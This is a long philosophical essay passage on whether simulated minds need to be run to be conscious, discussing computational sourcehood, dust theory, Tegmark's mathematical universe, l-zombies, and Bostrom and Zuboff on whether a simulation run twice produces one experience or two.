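Krumm and Müller think speed is the wrong focus. To discuss free will, they imagine a cook called John who chooses his breakfast from thousands of possibilities. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan John and his flat in perfect detail and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates him. Krumm and Müller assume for the sake of argument that physics is deterministic and computable.

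If the computer finishes before breakfast, the scientists can tell John what he is about to choose. If it finishes later, they can open the safe and show him that it arrived at the omelette without using his thoughts that morning. Krumm and Müller argue that John must be equally free, or equally unfree, in both cases. They care whether the computer had to go through something that corresponds to his memory of his wife. If it did, then we can identify John with the pattern of those thoughts instead of with the matter in his flat, and he is the source of the decision even in the computation inside the safe.

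They call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if other processes can typically reproduce its outputs only by simulating it almost exactly, step by step, with all its functionally relevant parts, however long this takes. They conjecture that most processes have it. In terms of Turing machines, a universal machine *U* takes a description *p* of another machine *T* and an input *x*, and gives the output *T* would give for *x*. The conjecture is that, for most *T*, *U* can do this only by some form of step-by-step simulation.

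Universal machines in textbooks do work this way. If *C*_T(*x*, *t*) is the complete configuration of *T* after *t* steps on input *x*, then for one standard design

*C*_T(*x*, *t*) = φ(*C*_U(*p*, *x*, τ(*t*))).

Here τ(*t*) is the moment when *U* finishes simulating step *t*, and φ is a simple rule for reading *T*'s configuration from *U*'s. An observer could follow John's thoughts by applying φ at each moment τ(*t*).

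But not every universal machine simulates every other machine like this. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that calculates an enormous prime number and then halts without printing anything. A designer can add a check to *U* that detects this machine's description and halts at once. The prime-calculating machine and the modified *U* are then related as Day and Word are. Krumm and Müller get infinitely many exceptions by adding internal states that the prime-calculating machine never uses, so they require only that the claim hold for a sufficiently diverse range of machines.

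It is harder to specify which reading rules φ to allow. Krumm and Müller prove that if φ can be any computable function, a machine that only counts steps simulates every other machine *T*, because φ can take the count *t* and run *T* for *t* steps itself. They prove that this happens even if φ's running time is at most proportional to the length of what it reads. So if we restrict the translator between a waterfall and a chess program, as Aaronson proposes, a time limit that seems strict can still let the translator do all the computation.

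Insisting on simple rules also excludes too much. In another construction, a universal machine simulates *T* step by step but keeps nearly all of *T*'s working memory encrypted, with a key that takes extremely long to compute. John's thoughts would pass through the machine in the right order, but no simple φ could decode them. Krumm and Müller argue this informally, from three explicit assumptions. They suggest that φ should preserve structure, so that similar configurations of *T* correspond to similar configurations of *U*. They show that the counting machine fails this condition under one natural measure of similarity. However, they have no general definition of "similar", and the conjecture remains unproved.

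Under their definition of simulation, Hashlife doesn't simulate a pattern when it skips steps. Each configuration of *T* needs its own configuration of the simulating machine, in the same order, so a machine that finishes in fewer steps than *T* hasn't simulated it. Rokicki's computer can't have performed a trillion operations in the second it took to run the breeder, so it didn't simulate the breeder step by step. If the conjecture is true, computing what a person does is unlikely to be as easy to shorten as computing the breeder.

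That would help Yudkowsky rule out a formula that gives the woman's diary without passing through the states of her brain. But the conjecture concerns universal machines, which have to give the right output for every program and every input. Producing the diary of this one day takes only a machine that prints a single text, and such a machine exists whether or not anyone could find it without simulating her.

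## A mind written down but never run

A machine that prints the diary exists only mathematically until somebody builds it. Day also exists mathematically before anyone types its code, and its rules and starting state already determine when the woman reaches for the pan. If those facts are enough for her to feel pain, nobody needs to run the program. Otherwise, a computationalist has to explain what running it adds.

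### What a tape can hold

*The conscious tape* begins with William Rapaport's remark that computationalism should say that cognition is computable, not that it *is* computation. The post applies this to consciousness: if consciousness is the result of a computation, anyone can write that result on a tape. To deny that the tape is conscious, we would have to say that the result stops being conscious when someone copies it from a moving form to a still one, even if no information is lost. The post argues that anyone who would accept copying a mind from nerve cells to Tinkertoys has no good reason to object to this further copy.

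If consciousness is the computing itself, something besides the output has to matter. The author considers the information a machine erases as it works and the time the program takes, and finds neither convincing. The author argues that any other side effect could also be recorded on the tape, and that if it is missing, someone left it out of the representation.

This last argument confuses recording a property with having it. A tape can record that a processor was hot while the tape itself stays cool. Similarly, someone could write beside every state in a trace that it caused the next, but the marks on the tape still wouldn't cause one another, so the tape would describe a run in the causal sense without being one.

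One commenter found the idea of a conscious tape more acceptable after distinguishing Tape A, which holds only a small end result such as a chess move, from Tape B, which holds the whole history of the computation. The commenter is comfortable calling Tape B conscious. In Day's case, Tape A would hold the word "done", and Tape B would hold every state of the woman's brain and surroundings. Someone objected that a log is not the program, and the commenter answered that we would trace a thought in the log in essentially the same way as in the working machine.

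If the information on Tape B is enough for the woman's experience, it is hard to deny that a starting tape, holding only Day's code and starting state, is also enough before anyone has run it. By the post's definition, two things have the same information if an observer can translate each into the other. Since Day takes no input, an observer can turn the starting tape into Tape B by running the program, and turn Tape B back into the starting tape by discarding the later states.

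| What exists | How a reader could find out about the burn |
|---|---|
| Tape A, with the output | The tape doesn't contain enough information |
| Tape B, with the whole trace | Find the entry for breakfast and decode it |
| The starting tape | Work through the program as far as breakfast |
| No tape | Specify the program, then work through it |

Someone who wants to accept only Tape B could borrow Aaronson's restriction on translators, because decoding one entry of Tape B takes little work, while turning the starting tape into Tape B takes the whole computation. But the woman's pain would then depend on how easily somebody could read about it, which seems odd.

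### States scattered like dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) goes further and leaves out the tape. In it, Paul Durham runs a simulation of himself, called a Copy, out of order. The computer jumps to the Copy's state ten seconds ahead, then computes the states in between in reverse order. The Copy notices nothing strange, because each state includes memories of the moments that should have come before it.

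In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan admits that such a jump would almost certainly be impossible, because a computer would have to work out thousands of intermediate states to find the later one. He suggests that the computer could do this first in some obscure format, with only the states in the ordinary format counting as the Copy's. This version is possible, but it makes the example less persuasive, because the obscure computation is a run in the causal sense and goes through the states in their normal order. A computationalist can therefore say that the Copy lived its ten seconds during that computation.

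Dust theory is the general idea behind the experiment. A commenter under the LessWrong post *getting over dust theory* summarises it as the claim that if the world is just a succession of states, it shouldn't matter whether they occur one after another or in the same place. Day's states could then be scattered across space and time, with no computer involved, and the woman would still have her morning. If someone switched off a computer halfway through running Day, her morning would continue, because the remaining states would exist elsewhere.

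The theory assumes that the right states are enough for experience, whatever their order and position, and that the dust is varied enough to contain them. It also assumes that earlier states don't have to produce later ones. Egan explains that, according to the theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. Putnam's argument about the rock assumed less, since he took the rock's states in the order they occurred.

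Even if causality is only correlation, the dust may not contain the right correlations. In a working computer, the state (3, 3) of the counting program leads to (4, 6) whenever it occurs. In the dust, (3, 3) need not occur with (4, 6) more often than with any other state. We find the right sequence only by picking out the states that fit, just as a doctor could link any pill with recovery by ignoring the patients who died. A dust theorist can reply that nobody has to select the states, because every selection exists anyway. But the dust then also contains selections in which (3, 3) leads to something else, so it is unclear why the correlation holds in any interesting sense.

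A single state may also be too brief to contain an experience. A felt moment seems to last a noticeable fraction of a second, long enough for nerve cells to fire several times. If an experience needs activity over a whole stretch of time, the separate states may contain no experience, whether or not they are scattered. The theory could still allow longer stretches to be out of order, but something would then have to hold together the states within each stretch.

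Durham's experiments can't resolve these doubts. Egan agrees that they prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines its final state, however the computer runs the computation. Durham also tries to find evidence by starting a simulated world in a state that no earlier state could have produced. He thinks that if he later found himself in that world and traced its history back to this state, no other history could explain his experience.

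The mathematician Yair Glasner told Egan about a problem with this plan. Moore and Myhill proved that a cellular automaton (a grid of cells with a fixed rule, like Life) can have states that no earlier state leads to only if it also has states with more than one possible past. The small machine with rules A to B, B to C, C to B and D to C shows the same pattern. Nothing leads to A or D, but both A and C lead to B, and both B and D lead to C. Someone who finds the machine in C can't tell whether it was in B or D before. Durham might be unable to trace his world's history for the same reason.

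### Tegmark's memory stick

Tegmark reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Mathematical Universe*. He assumes that a physical world exists independently of humans. A complete description of it would then have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle". That would leave only abstract things and the relations between them, which he calls a mathematical structure.

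Different labels can describe the same structure. Suppose we add 0 and 1 by the usual rules except that 1 + 1 = 0. "Even" and "odd" behave the same way, since two odd numbers add up to an even one. Tegmark says these are two descriptions of one structure. He applies the same principle to physics and concludes that a structure that matches our world in all its relations *is* our world, not just a description of it.

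He then asks, following the physicist John Wheeler, why these equations and not others govern a real world. He answers that every mathematical structure exists physically. A computer simulation is also a mathematical structure, so on this view the woman in Day exists whether or not anyone runs the program.

Tegmark argues that a structure's inhabitants can experience time even though the structure itself doesn't change. He compares the structure to a whole videotape rather than a single frame. A computer simulating it could just store the tape. He thinks a complete description of our universe, with all its quantum branches, would probably fit on a memory stick, because the laws of physics allow so much compression. He finds it absurd that the existence of this stick could affect whether the people it describes are real.

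We can agree with Tegmark that the stick makes no difference and still reject his conclusion. It might make no difference because the people are real without it, or because a description doesn't make anyone real. His argument depends on the principle that a structure matching the world is the world, which assumes that the world has no properties except its relations. Tegmark dismisses any further properties because they would have no observable effects. An opponent can reply that actually happening is such a property, and that a person with a burnt hand observes it. Tegmark could answer that the woman in an unrun copy of Day would say the same.

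Even if our world is a mathematical structure, it also doesn't follow that every mathematical structure is a world. Tegmark gets from the first claim to the second by denying that physical existence adds anything to mathematical existence. Wheeler's question gives him a reason to want this premise, because it removes an unexplained difference between our equations and the rest. But someone can accept that our world is mathematical and still think the difference is real.

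### Why experience is orderly

If all possible minds exist, it is surprising that our own experience makes so much sense. Egan says he doesn't take dust theory very seriously, although he has never heard a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. He considers the order in our universe strong evidence against it.

Suppose the woman's thoughts at breakfast don't settle thirty yes-or-no details of her kitchen. There are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, ways to fill them in, and the dust contains them all. Only a few would fit the laws of physics as she knows them. In the rest, the kettle might change colour for no reason or a cup might vanish, but she would still be there to see it. An observer picked at random from the dust should therefore expect chaos, but we find simple laws that apply everywhere.

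Tegmark's view excludes the many things we can imagine that have no exact mathematical definition. But a chaotic kitchen can be defined exactly, even if the definition is long. Tegmark therefore considers giving each structure a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits in its description. A structure whose description is ten bits shorter would then count 1,024 times as much, which would favour worlds with simple laws. He admits that the weights depend on how we encode structures as bits, and that no encoding is the obvious choice.

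Tegmark introduces these weights only as a possibility, but they complicate his picture. He wanted to avoid an unexplained division between real and unreal structures. If structures have weights, all of them are real but some count for more, and that difference also needs an explanation. He asks whether a simulation might exist "more" if someone also runs it, although he doubts that running it makes any difference to what exists.

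The view also gives people less reason to try to change anything. Readers asked Egan why his characters pursue their goals if the same events must happen to versions of them regardless. He replied that the idea would make some people passive but not others, and that he chose the more interesting story.

### A description and an event

People who think that running matters start from the fact that pains happen at particular times. The woman's pain begins at breakfast and fades later in the morning. But the mathematical fact that she burns her hand at a certain step of Day never begins or ends, and it was just as true before anyone had built a computer.

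A commenter on *The conscious tape* distinguishes being conscious within a context from existing in a conscious way, which also requires the context to be real. Durham has thoughts in *Permutation City*, but it doesn't follow that he has ever had one outside the novel. Day describes its woman in much more detail than any novel could, but adding detail to a description doesn't make what it describes happen, and nothing in a program's definition implies that a machine runs it.

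Several writers emphasize the difference between a description and what it describes. According to *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024), an algorithm is a description of the systems that implement it and has none of their qualitative properties. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the example of a storm, which consists of actual pressure gradients and moving moisture, not a model of them. McCabe (2005), in *Universe creation on a computer*, argues that a digital simulation has no objective relation to the system it represents, so it can exist only as a physical process in the computer's components.

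If these arguments are right, the woman feels nothing even when someone runs Day, which is a result computationalists don't want. McCabe accepts it and concludes that nobody could live inside a digital simulation.

A computationalist can take a middle position. Computationalism is about systems that implement the right program, so it implies nothing about programs that no system implements. On this view the woman needs a physical computer, but its materials don't matter.

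Moravec thinks the physical side matters much less. He says the conscious inhabitants of simulations "can be implemented in any way at all", and that the soul lies in abstract relationships. But it doesn't follow that they need no implementation.

Arguments about time leave a similar gap. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) describes a case in which the hard drives holding a simulated world are lost, and ten years later a graduate student recovers them and restarts the simulation. Its inhabitants would notice no interruption, just as they wouldn't notice if the computer ran at half speed. This suggests that their experience doesn't depend on how fast the simulation runs or whether it runs continuously in our time, but it may still depend on the steps happening at some time.

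Some computationalists may worry that requiring the steps to happen adds something non-computational to their theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that theorists usually define algorithms purely by their changes of state, so special requirements about timing would violate the letter of computational functionalism, though arguably not its spirit. Requiring a run is more modest, because the changes of state must occur but can do so at any speed.

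### Programs that would be conscious if run

This position still needs an answer to Tegmark's point that the woman in an unrun program would insist that she exists. People on LessWrong call such cases "l-zombies", a term that the contributor haskallcurry credits to another contributor, Benya. The name comes from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experience. An l-zombie (the "l" is for "logical") is a program that would compute a person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that isn't conscious because nobody does.

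If someone ran such a program, the person in it would say, "I have experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie." We say the same about ourselves. There are far more possible minds than any ordinary finite universe could run, so perhaps we should conclude that we are probably l-zombies too.

This argument combines two different situations. If somebody runs Day, the woman can think that she has experiences, and on the view in question she is right. If nobody runs it, she has no experiences, but she doesn't think anything either. The argument makes her mistaken only by taking her thoughts from the first situation and her lack of experience from the second. On this view, everyone who thinks they have experiences is correct, so Tegmark's opponents can consistently trust their own experience. This doesn't refute Tegmark, who holds that the woman can think this even if nobody runs Day.

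A related worry is that the mathematics seems to explain everything the woman would say, including "I am conscious", without any need for consciousness. haskallcurry considers l-zombies a problem for the idea that simulations cause consciousness, and concludes that software, including large language models, can't be conscious. However, the mathematics explains only which words would appear if a machine ran the program. If the words do appear on a screen, the explanation must also include the machine running the program, even though running it doesn't change which words they are.

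An unrun program can also affect the world if somebody predicts what it would do. Suppose a reliable forecaster tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she runs a simulated man, tells him the result, and asks him to give up £10 that would otherwise go to a hospital. If it lands tails, she never runs him, but she gives the hospital £1,000 if she predicts he would have given up the £10.

If the man cares only about the hospital, he would do better on average with a policy of giving up the £10. He may reason that he is having experiences, so the coin must have landed heads, and he should keep the £10 for the hospital. But if the coin lands tails, the forecaster will predict this reasoning and the hospital will lose £1,000. He can adopt the policy of giving up the £10 without doubting that he is conscious. This leaves open whether the forecaster can work out his answer without running him.

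### Working out what a program would say

Going through a program's steps counts as running it. A tool that reads a program's text, works out each state from the one before, and reports what the program would have printed is an interpreter, even if it is described as never running programs. A clerk who follows the same rules with pencil and paper is also running the program in the causal sense, because each written state leads the clerk to write the next. A computationalist should therefore expect the woman to feel her burn if the clerk works through Day.

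Working out what a program would do doesn't always have the same effects as running it on its usual machine. If a clerk works through a dam's control program and finds that it would open the gates, the gates stay shut. But a computationalist can't use this example to argue that the clerk's work causes the woman no pain, because the gates are outside the computer, whereas her pain is supposed to depend on the computation alone.

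A proof can establish a program's result without going through the program's steps. For the program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100, the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 5050, and the formula's proof contains none of the running totals.

Some methods go through steps, but not the program's own. To find out whether the sum is even, we need only keep track of whether the counter and the total are odd or even:

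| Step | Counter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Odd | Even |
| 1 | Even | Odd |
| 2 | Odd | Odd |
| 3 | Even | Even |
| 4 | Odd | Even |

The pattern repeats every four steps, and the program takes a hundred, so the final total is even. We learned this by running a machine with four states instead of the program itself, which has many more.

Someone might learn about Day in the same way. Suppose an analyst can prove that the woman always picks up the pan by its handle, whatever she is thinking about, and that the handle is hot that morning. The analyst then knows that she would burn her hand. The analyst hasn't computed the brain activity that a computationalist considers enough for the pain, so we can sometimes know that a simulated person would suffer without making anyone suffer.

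The forecaster with the coin may not need to study the man's program. She might use how similar people have answered to predict his decision without running him, just as someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000. But if she works out his thoughts one after another until he reaches his decision, she has run him, and he may have had experiences even though the coin landed tails.

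The forecaster can take fewer shortcuts when the questions are more detailed. To spend hours answering any question exactly as the man would, she might have to compute something close to his actual thoughts, as Krumm and Müller's conjecture suggests. She could also compute some parts of his brain in full and estimate the rest, so there may be no exact point at which her analysis becomes a run. For Tegmark, the man's experience doesn't depend on where that point is, because she is only finding out about a mind that exists anyway. But if experience has to happen in time, her method could determine whether he has any.

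## The same simulation run twice

If pain has to happen in time, running a program twice may make the same pain happen twice. Suppose a program called Hour simulates a man alone in a room with a severe toothache for sixty minutes. Like Day, it takes no input and prints "done" at the end. Engineers run it on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the computer goes through the same states both times. On Tuesday the man remembers nothing of Monday, because he starts in the same state.

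In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers two brains in identical states and names two possible views of how many experiences there are. According to Duplication, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike. According to Unification, there is one experience, which both brains support. He leaves aside whether there are one or two persons, since one person might have two experiences, or two persons might share one. He takes Unification to apply even to brains in distant galaxies or millions of years ago, so it would also apply to a simulation run on Monday and again on Tuesday.

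### Bostrom's case for two experiences

Bostrom argues that the choice affects what we should do and believe. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain gives us no reason to object to the copying. Bostrom finds it implausible that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else.

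He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case random physical processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, every experience we might cause would then exist anyway, so nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 K. Nearly everyone who measures it will read 2.7, but a few people with faulty instruments will read 3.1. In an infinite universe, both experiences occur. Bostrom argues that a reading of 2.7 is still evidence, because that experience is far more common if the temperature is 2.7. If each exact experience occurred only once, however many brains had it, the two readings would be equally common and we would learn nothing from ours.

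Bruno Marchal, who devised the movie-graph argument, replied to Bostrom on a discussion list in 2008. He accepted the defence of Duplication for anyone who assumes physicalism, but called the argument about ethics in an infinite universe "wishful thinking". He thinks ethics survives instead because some histories are rare relative to others, even if all of them occur. But if it matters how common a history is, a second run of Hour might matter too.

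Bostrom also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he writes, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34. A defender of Unification can instead say that your brain supports experience all evening, and that for most of that time other brains support the same experience.

### The case for one experience

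Zuboff's *One Self* (1990) gives the fullest defence of Unification. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist exchanges a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other, and it seems that each experience stays where it was. The same seems true of the second, third and fourth exchanges. But after the fourth, all the matter has changed ends, just as if the scientist had swapped the whole brains, and in that case we would have said that the experiences had moved. Zuboff doubts that the way the matter was exchanged could determine whether the experiences moved. He concludes that there was only one experience from the start.

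Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. If we swap the first halves of two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*, we change the copies, but there is still one novel and one Huck. The novel also survives if we burn one copy. He thinks an experience is likewise one thing that can occur in many brains and at many times, so Tuesday's run of Hour would be a second copy of Monday's pain.

Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout the exchange, no matter how we decide which brain is which. If we swap the water between two full glasses a quarter at a time, we may not know which glassful is which, but there are still two glassfuls.

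The comparison with a novel may appeal more to computationalists, who already think that a mind's material doesn't matter. If only the pattern matters, repeating it seems to add nothing. But computationalism is about running a program, and a run is more like a performance of a play than its text. An actor who really gets slapped in one performance is slapped again in the next, even though the play is the same. The exchange of brain quarters doesn't show that pain, unlike the slap, happens only once when the program is run twice.

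Zuboff also has a statistical argument. On the usual view, you exist only because particular matter happened to come together in the right form, which was extremely unlikely. If any matter in that form would have done, your existence is less surprising. He imagines being woken because one of two aunts phoned a bookshop and found *Huckleberry Finn*. One aunt would have asked whether the shop had the novel anywhere, the other only whether it was the book nearest the phone. Since he is awake, the first aunt probably made the call. But the sleeper exists whether or not anyone wakes him, whereas nobody was waiting to come into existence before you did. The argument also concerns persons rather than experiences. Even if it succeeds, the same person could have two separate experiences, such as one toothache on Monday and another on Tuesday.

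Vacchablogga's *The identity of indiscernible experiences* (2019), a blog post, derives a limited form of Unification from the view that experiences have no location in space. Two identical billiard balls are distinct because they are in different places. If experiences have no location, nothing distinguishes two that feel the same and occur at the same time. The argument would merge only simultaneous experiences, so Hour would still cause two pains.

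The post treats the result as a reason to reject the view that experiences have no location. Suppose a million people are in the same extreme pain. Unification implies that things would be worse if one of them stayed in that pain and the others had barely noticeable pains, because there would be more distinct pains. Partly relieving one person's pain could make things worse for the same reason.

### What each view forbids

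On Wednesday, the engineers replay Monday's states from a record. People disagree about whether a replay has experiences, so there are at least four ways to count the hours of pain.

| View | Before Monday | After Monday's run | After Tuesday's run | After Wednesday's replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every causal run has its own experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Every occurrence of the right states has its own experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
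| All matching runs share one experience | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pain exists mathematically without a run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we consider only the man's pain, the first view forbids both runs but allows the replay. The second forbids all three. The third forbids only Monday's run, and allows even that if someone has already run Hour elsewhere. The fourth allows all three, because the engineers can't add to the pain.

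The third view makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Suppose one engineer runs Hour on Monday and another runs it on Tuesday, each knowing that the other will run it regardless. Either could say that the pain would have existed without her. The view also gives too much weight to small differences. If the second engineer changes the simulated walls the man sees from white to green, his experience no longer matches Monday's, and she causes another hour of pain that she would not have caused if she had left the walls white.

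Someone could instead accept that there are two experiences but give the second less weight. A commenter under *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* suggests that people may prefer an option that guarantees some copy of a person survives either because they believe in Unification or because they think two identical streams of experience are not worth twice as much as one. The latter view has some appeal for pleasant lives, if we value variety. It is less convincing for a toothache, which is bad because of how it feels to the man, and it feels the same to him in the second run.

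### Between one run and two

After arguing for Duplication, Bostrom asks when one run becomes two. He imagines a copper-wire computer that simulates a mind and its surroundings. He first pictures a plane along the middle of each wire, with no current crossing it. He then puts a sheet of insulation along that plane, and finally moves the two halves apart. Doing the same to every gate and memory cell produces two computers running the same program.

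Making the wires thicker does not produce a second run, because the amount of current plays no part in the computation. Imagining a plane that divides each wire in half changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates things that were already independent. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when we insert insulation between the halves. Before then, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half, whereas afterwards each half would respond separately.

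However, nothing blocks either half during the run, and no current crossed the plane even before the insulation was added. The insulation is therefore like the metal in Olympia's gears, and Maudlin's supervenience thesis seems to imply that it makes no difference to the number of experiences. Someone who accepts the thesis could say that there were already two experiences without the insulation, but then a computer with thick wires could presumably have three or four.

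This kind of overcounting problem also arises for ordinary brains. Cutter points out in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* that your whole brain except one nerve cell also seems to be a candidate for consciousness. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) starts with two duplicates and pairs each part of one with its counterpart in the other, treating each pair as a single larger part. The larger part works while its halves agree and counts as broken if they ever differ. The combined system then has the same functional organisation as each duplicate, so it seems a functionalist must count three minds. If being inside a larger mind disqualifies the duplicates, only one mind is left. Pruss considers both results absurd and rejects standard functionalism.

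A functionalist could answer that overlapping systems share experiences instead of each having its own. Bostrom's requirement of insulation supports this answer, because neither Pruss's combined system nor a brain minus one cell is insulated from the system it overlaps.

Bostrom then inserts the insulation gradually, in two ways. In the first, he separates one component at a time. If we duplicate every gate but join the outputs before the next gate, we add no experience, because a single gate is too simple to support one. As the separate stretches grow, one eventually becomes large enough, and lasts long enough, to have supported some experience by itself. That part of the experience then occurs twice. Suppose Hour runs on two processors to guard against errors. There is one toothache if the processors combine their results after every operation, but two if they compare results only at the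 end.

The second way is to insulate everything at once, but with a leaky material that lets signals cross at random. The two halves might then stay separate for a whole run purely by luck. To decide what to say about luck, Bostrom considers a single computer with unreliable parts that happens to go through all the right states:

- If the parts could have failed but none did, he thinks the program ran.
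- If some parts failed and their random outputs happened to be right, he thinks it didn't, because the mechanisms that should have produced those outputs were switched off.
- If each part is random by nature, such as a gate that gives the right output 99% of the time, he thinks it ran to some degree.

In the last case, we can lower the 99% gradually until the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact percentage. It can't disappear piece by piece either, because all the parts are equally unreliable. He concludes that there can be a fraction of an experience. A pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 feels exactly the same, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two do.

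This gives him an objection to Chalmers's fading qualia argument. Chalmers thinks a person whose nerve cells were gradually replaced would notice if the experience of red faded. But if only the quantity of experience fell, the person would have nothing to notice.

Bostrom doesn't say how to calculate the quantity, and the obvious methods give different answers. If each gate is right 99% of the time, a thousand operations all go right in about one run in 23,000. If the quantity were this probability, it would be tiny for any simulated brain and would shrink as the run went on. We could instead measure how much each gate's output depends on its input. The gate outputs 1 with probability 0.99 when it should and 0.01 when it shouldn't, a difference of 0.98, which doesn't shrink with the length of the run. Bostrom also mentions a more cautious view, that it is indeterminate whether such a computer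 runs the program, and that fractions are one way to make our concept of a mind more precise. This view seems easier to accept because it doesn't require a hidden quantity that nobody could feel.

### Pain that the computer takes back

A simulation can repeat events even if its users start it only once. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr describes Time Warp, a method for dividing a simulation among several processors. Normally each processor has to wait for its neighbours, in case events in their parts of the simulated world affect its own. Under Time Warp, it runs ahead instead. If a message then arrives about an earlier moment, the processor restores its state from that moment and simulates from there again. The final result is always the same as it would be without Time Warp.

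Suppose one processor simulates the woman's kitchen in Day and another simulates the stairs outside. The kitchen simulation has reached 8:10, and she burnt her hand on a pan at 8:07. A delayed message then arrives about something that happened on the stairs at 8:05, so the kitchen processor goes back to 8:05 and runs again from there. If the message is about a neighbour's footsteps, too quiet to affect her, she burns her hand again in exactly the same way. If it says that a visitor rang the bell, she goes to the door and never touches the pan.

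Duplication implies two burns in the first case and one in the second, while unification implies one in each. If only the final history counts, there is one burn in the first case and none in the second, but it is hard to see why discarding the record of a pain should mean that nobody felt it. The woman won't remember the discarded burn, because her memories are part of the state that the processor restores, but people also forget pains that they did feel.

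Regehr mentions that a simulated person could be dead for a while before a rollback revives her, and might not die the second time. He asks whether people who object to this must also object to ordinary processors, which often begin work that they may have to discard. Bostrom's point about single gates suggests they need not, because a processor usually discards only a short series of instructions, probably too few to support an experience, whereas Time Warp sets no limit on how much it may discard.

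Day takes no input and its final history is fixed, but the number of burns may depend on how long messages take to travel between processors. If Duplication is true, we can't work out from a simulation's program alone how much pain it causes.

### A machine that nobody has switched on

A commenter on *The conscious tape* raised the opposite problem, of a run that hasn't happened, by asking whether we must switch on a dormant machine without input devices. The commenter suggested starting a counter instead, but that would fulfil any such duty far too easily, because the same counter would serve for every dormant machine in the world at once, and for Hour as well. If counting could give one machine a happy life, any ticking clock could give the man his toothache, and the engineers couldn't spare him by leaving the computer off. Anyone who thinks it matters whether the engineers run Hour should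 therefore reject the counter in both cases.

There is still the question of whether we have a duty to switch the machine on. Another commenter's comparison with a comatose patient fits a paused machine better than one that has never run. A paused machine may hold the state of someone who has already lived and made plans. If experience requires a run, nobody has yet felt anything in a machine that has never run, although its starting state may contain memories and wishes. Unification also oddly implies that we would have no reason to start the machine if the same program had already run elsewhere.

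The first commenter concluded that an intelligent being's rights don't divide neatly into a right to exist and a right to interact with the world. One reply suggests copying the machine's contents and giving the copy input and output devices, or running it for as long as its inhabitants would have wanted before adding them. This seems kinder than leaving the inhabitants isolated, but the program would no longer be closed.

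### Infinitely many machines on one computer

Counting runs may seem arbitrary. In April 2025, a LessWrong contributor described a hypervisor, a program that makes one computer behave like many virtual machines, in which every real number is the address of a machine. A user can start all the machines from 0 to 10 with one command, but the hypervisor runs only one virtual machine for the whole range. If the user then sends a command only to the machines from 0 to 5, the hypervisor copies that machine and runs one for each half of the range.

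A user could therefore start a simulated happy person at every address from 0 to 10. There are infinitely many of these addresses, more than there are whole numbers, but the computer does the work of only one machine. The contributor argues that if simulated minds matter morally, this command creates infinite happiness, and no later act can increase the total. We would then have to give up either adding up welfare or caring about simulated minds.

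Someone might object that the minds are all identical. The contributor answers that the hypervisor could replace the person's name on the screen with one calculated from the address, so that machine 3.14 shows "Charlie" and machine 1.41 shows "Peter". But this changes only the display. If the person heard the name and thought about it, the hypervisor would have to run a separate machine for each name.

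The argument doesn't affect Unification, which counts identical minds as one. It also fails against a view that counts physical processes, because Monday's and Tuesday's runs of Hour are two processes, while addresses 3.14 and 1.41 are two labels for one process. When a commenter made a similar point, the contributor replied that it is arbitrary to count what the hypervisor actually runs rather than the addresses it offers or the signals in the chips.

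The reply has some force against a view that relies only on counterfactuals. If the user had changed something at address 3.14 alone, the hypervisor would have made a copy, and the machine at 1.41 would have continued unchanged. In this respect the two addresses already behave like separate machines. However, a finite computer has room for only finitely many copies, so most of the addresses could never all diverge from one another.

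Bostrom's test for partly separated circuits gives a better answer. He asks whether the separate circuitry would have supported an experience if it had existed alone. Before the hypervisor makes a copy, address 3.14 has no circuitry of its own, only idle instructions for making some, much like a blocked Klara. The 2025 argument therefore refutes counting runs by address, but someone can still count them by the physical processes that carry them out. By that count, a user who starts Hour twice might cause only one hour of pain if the computer detects that the programs match and carries out each step once for both.
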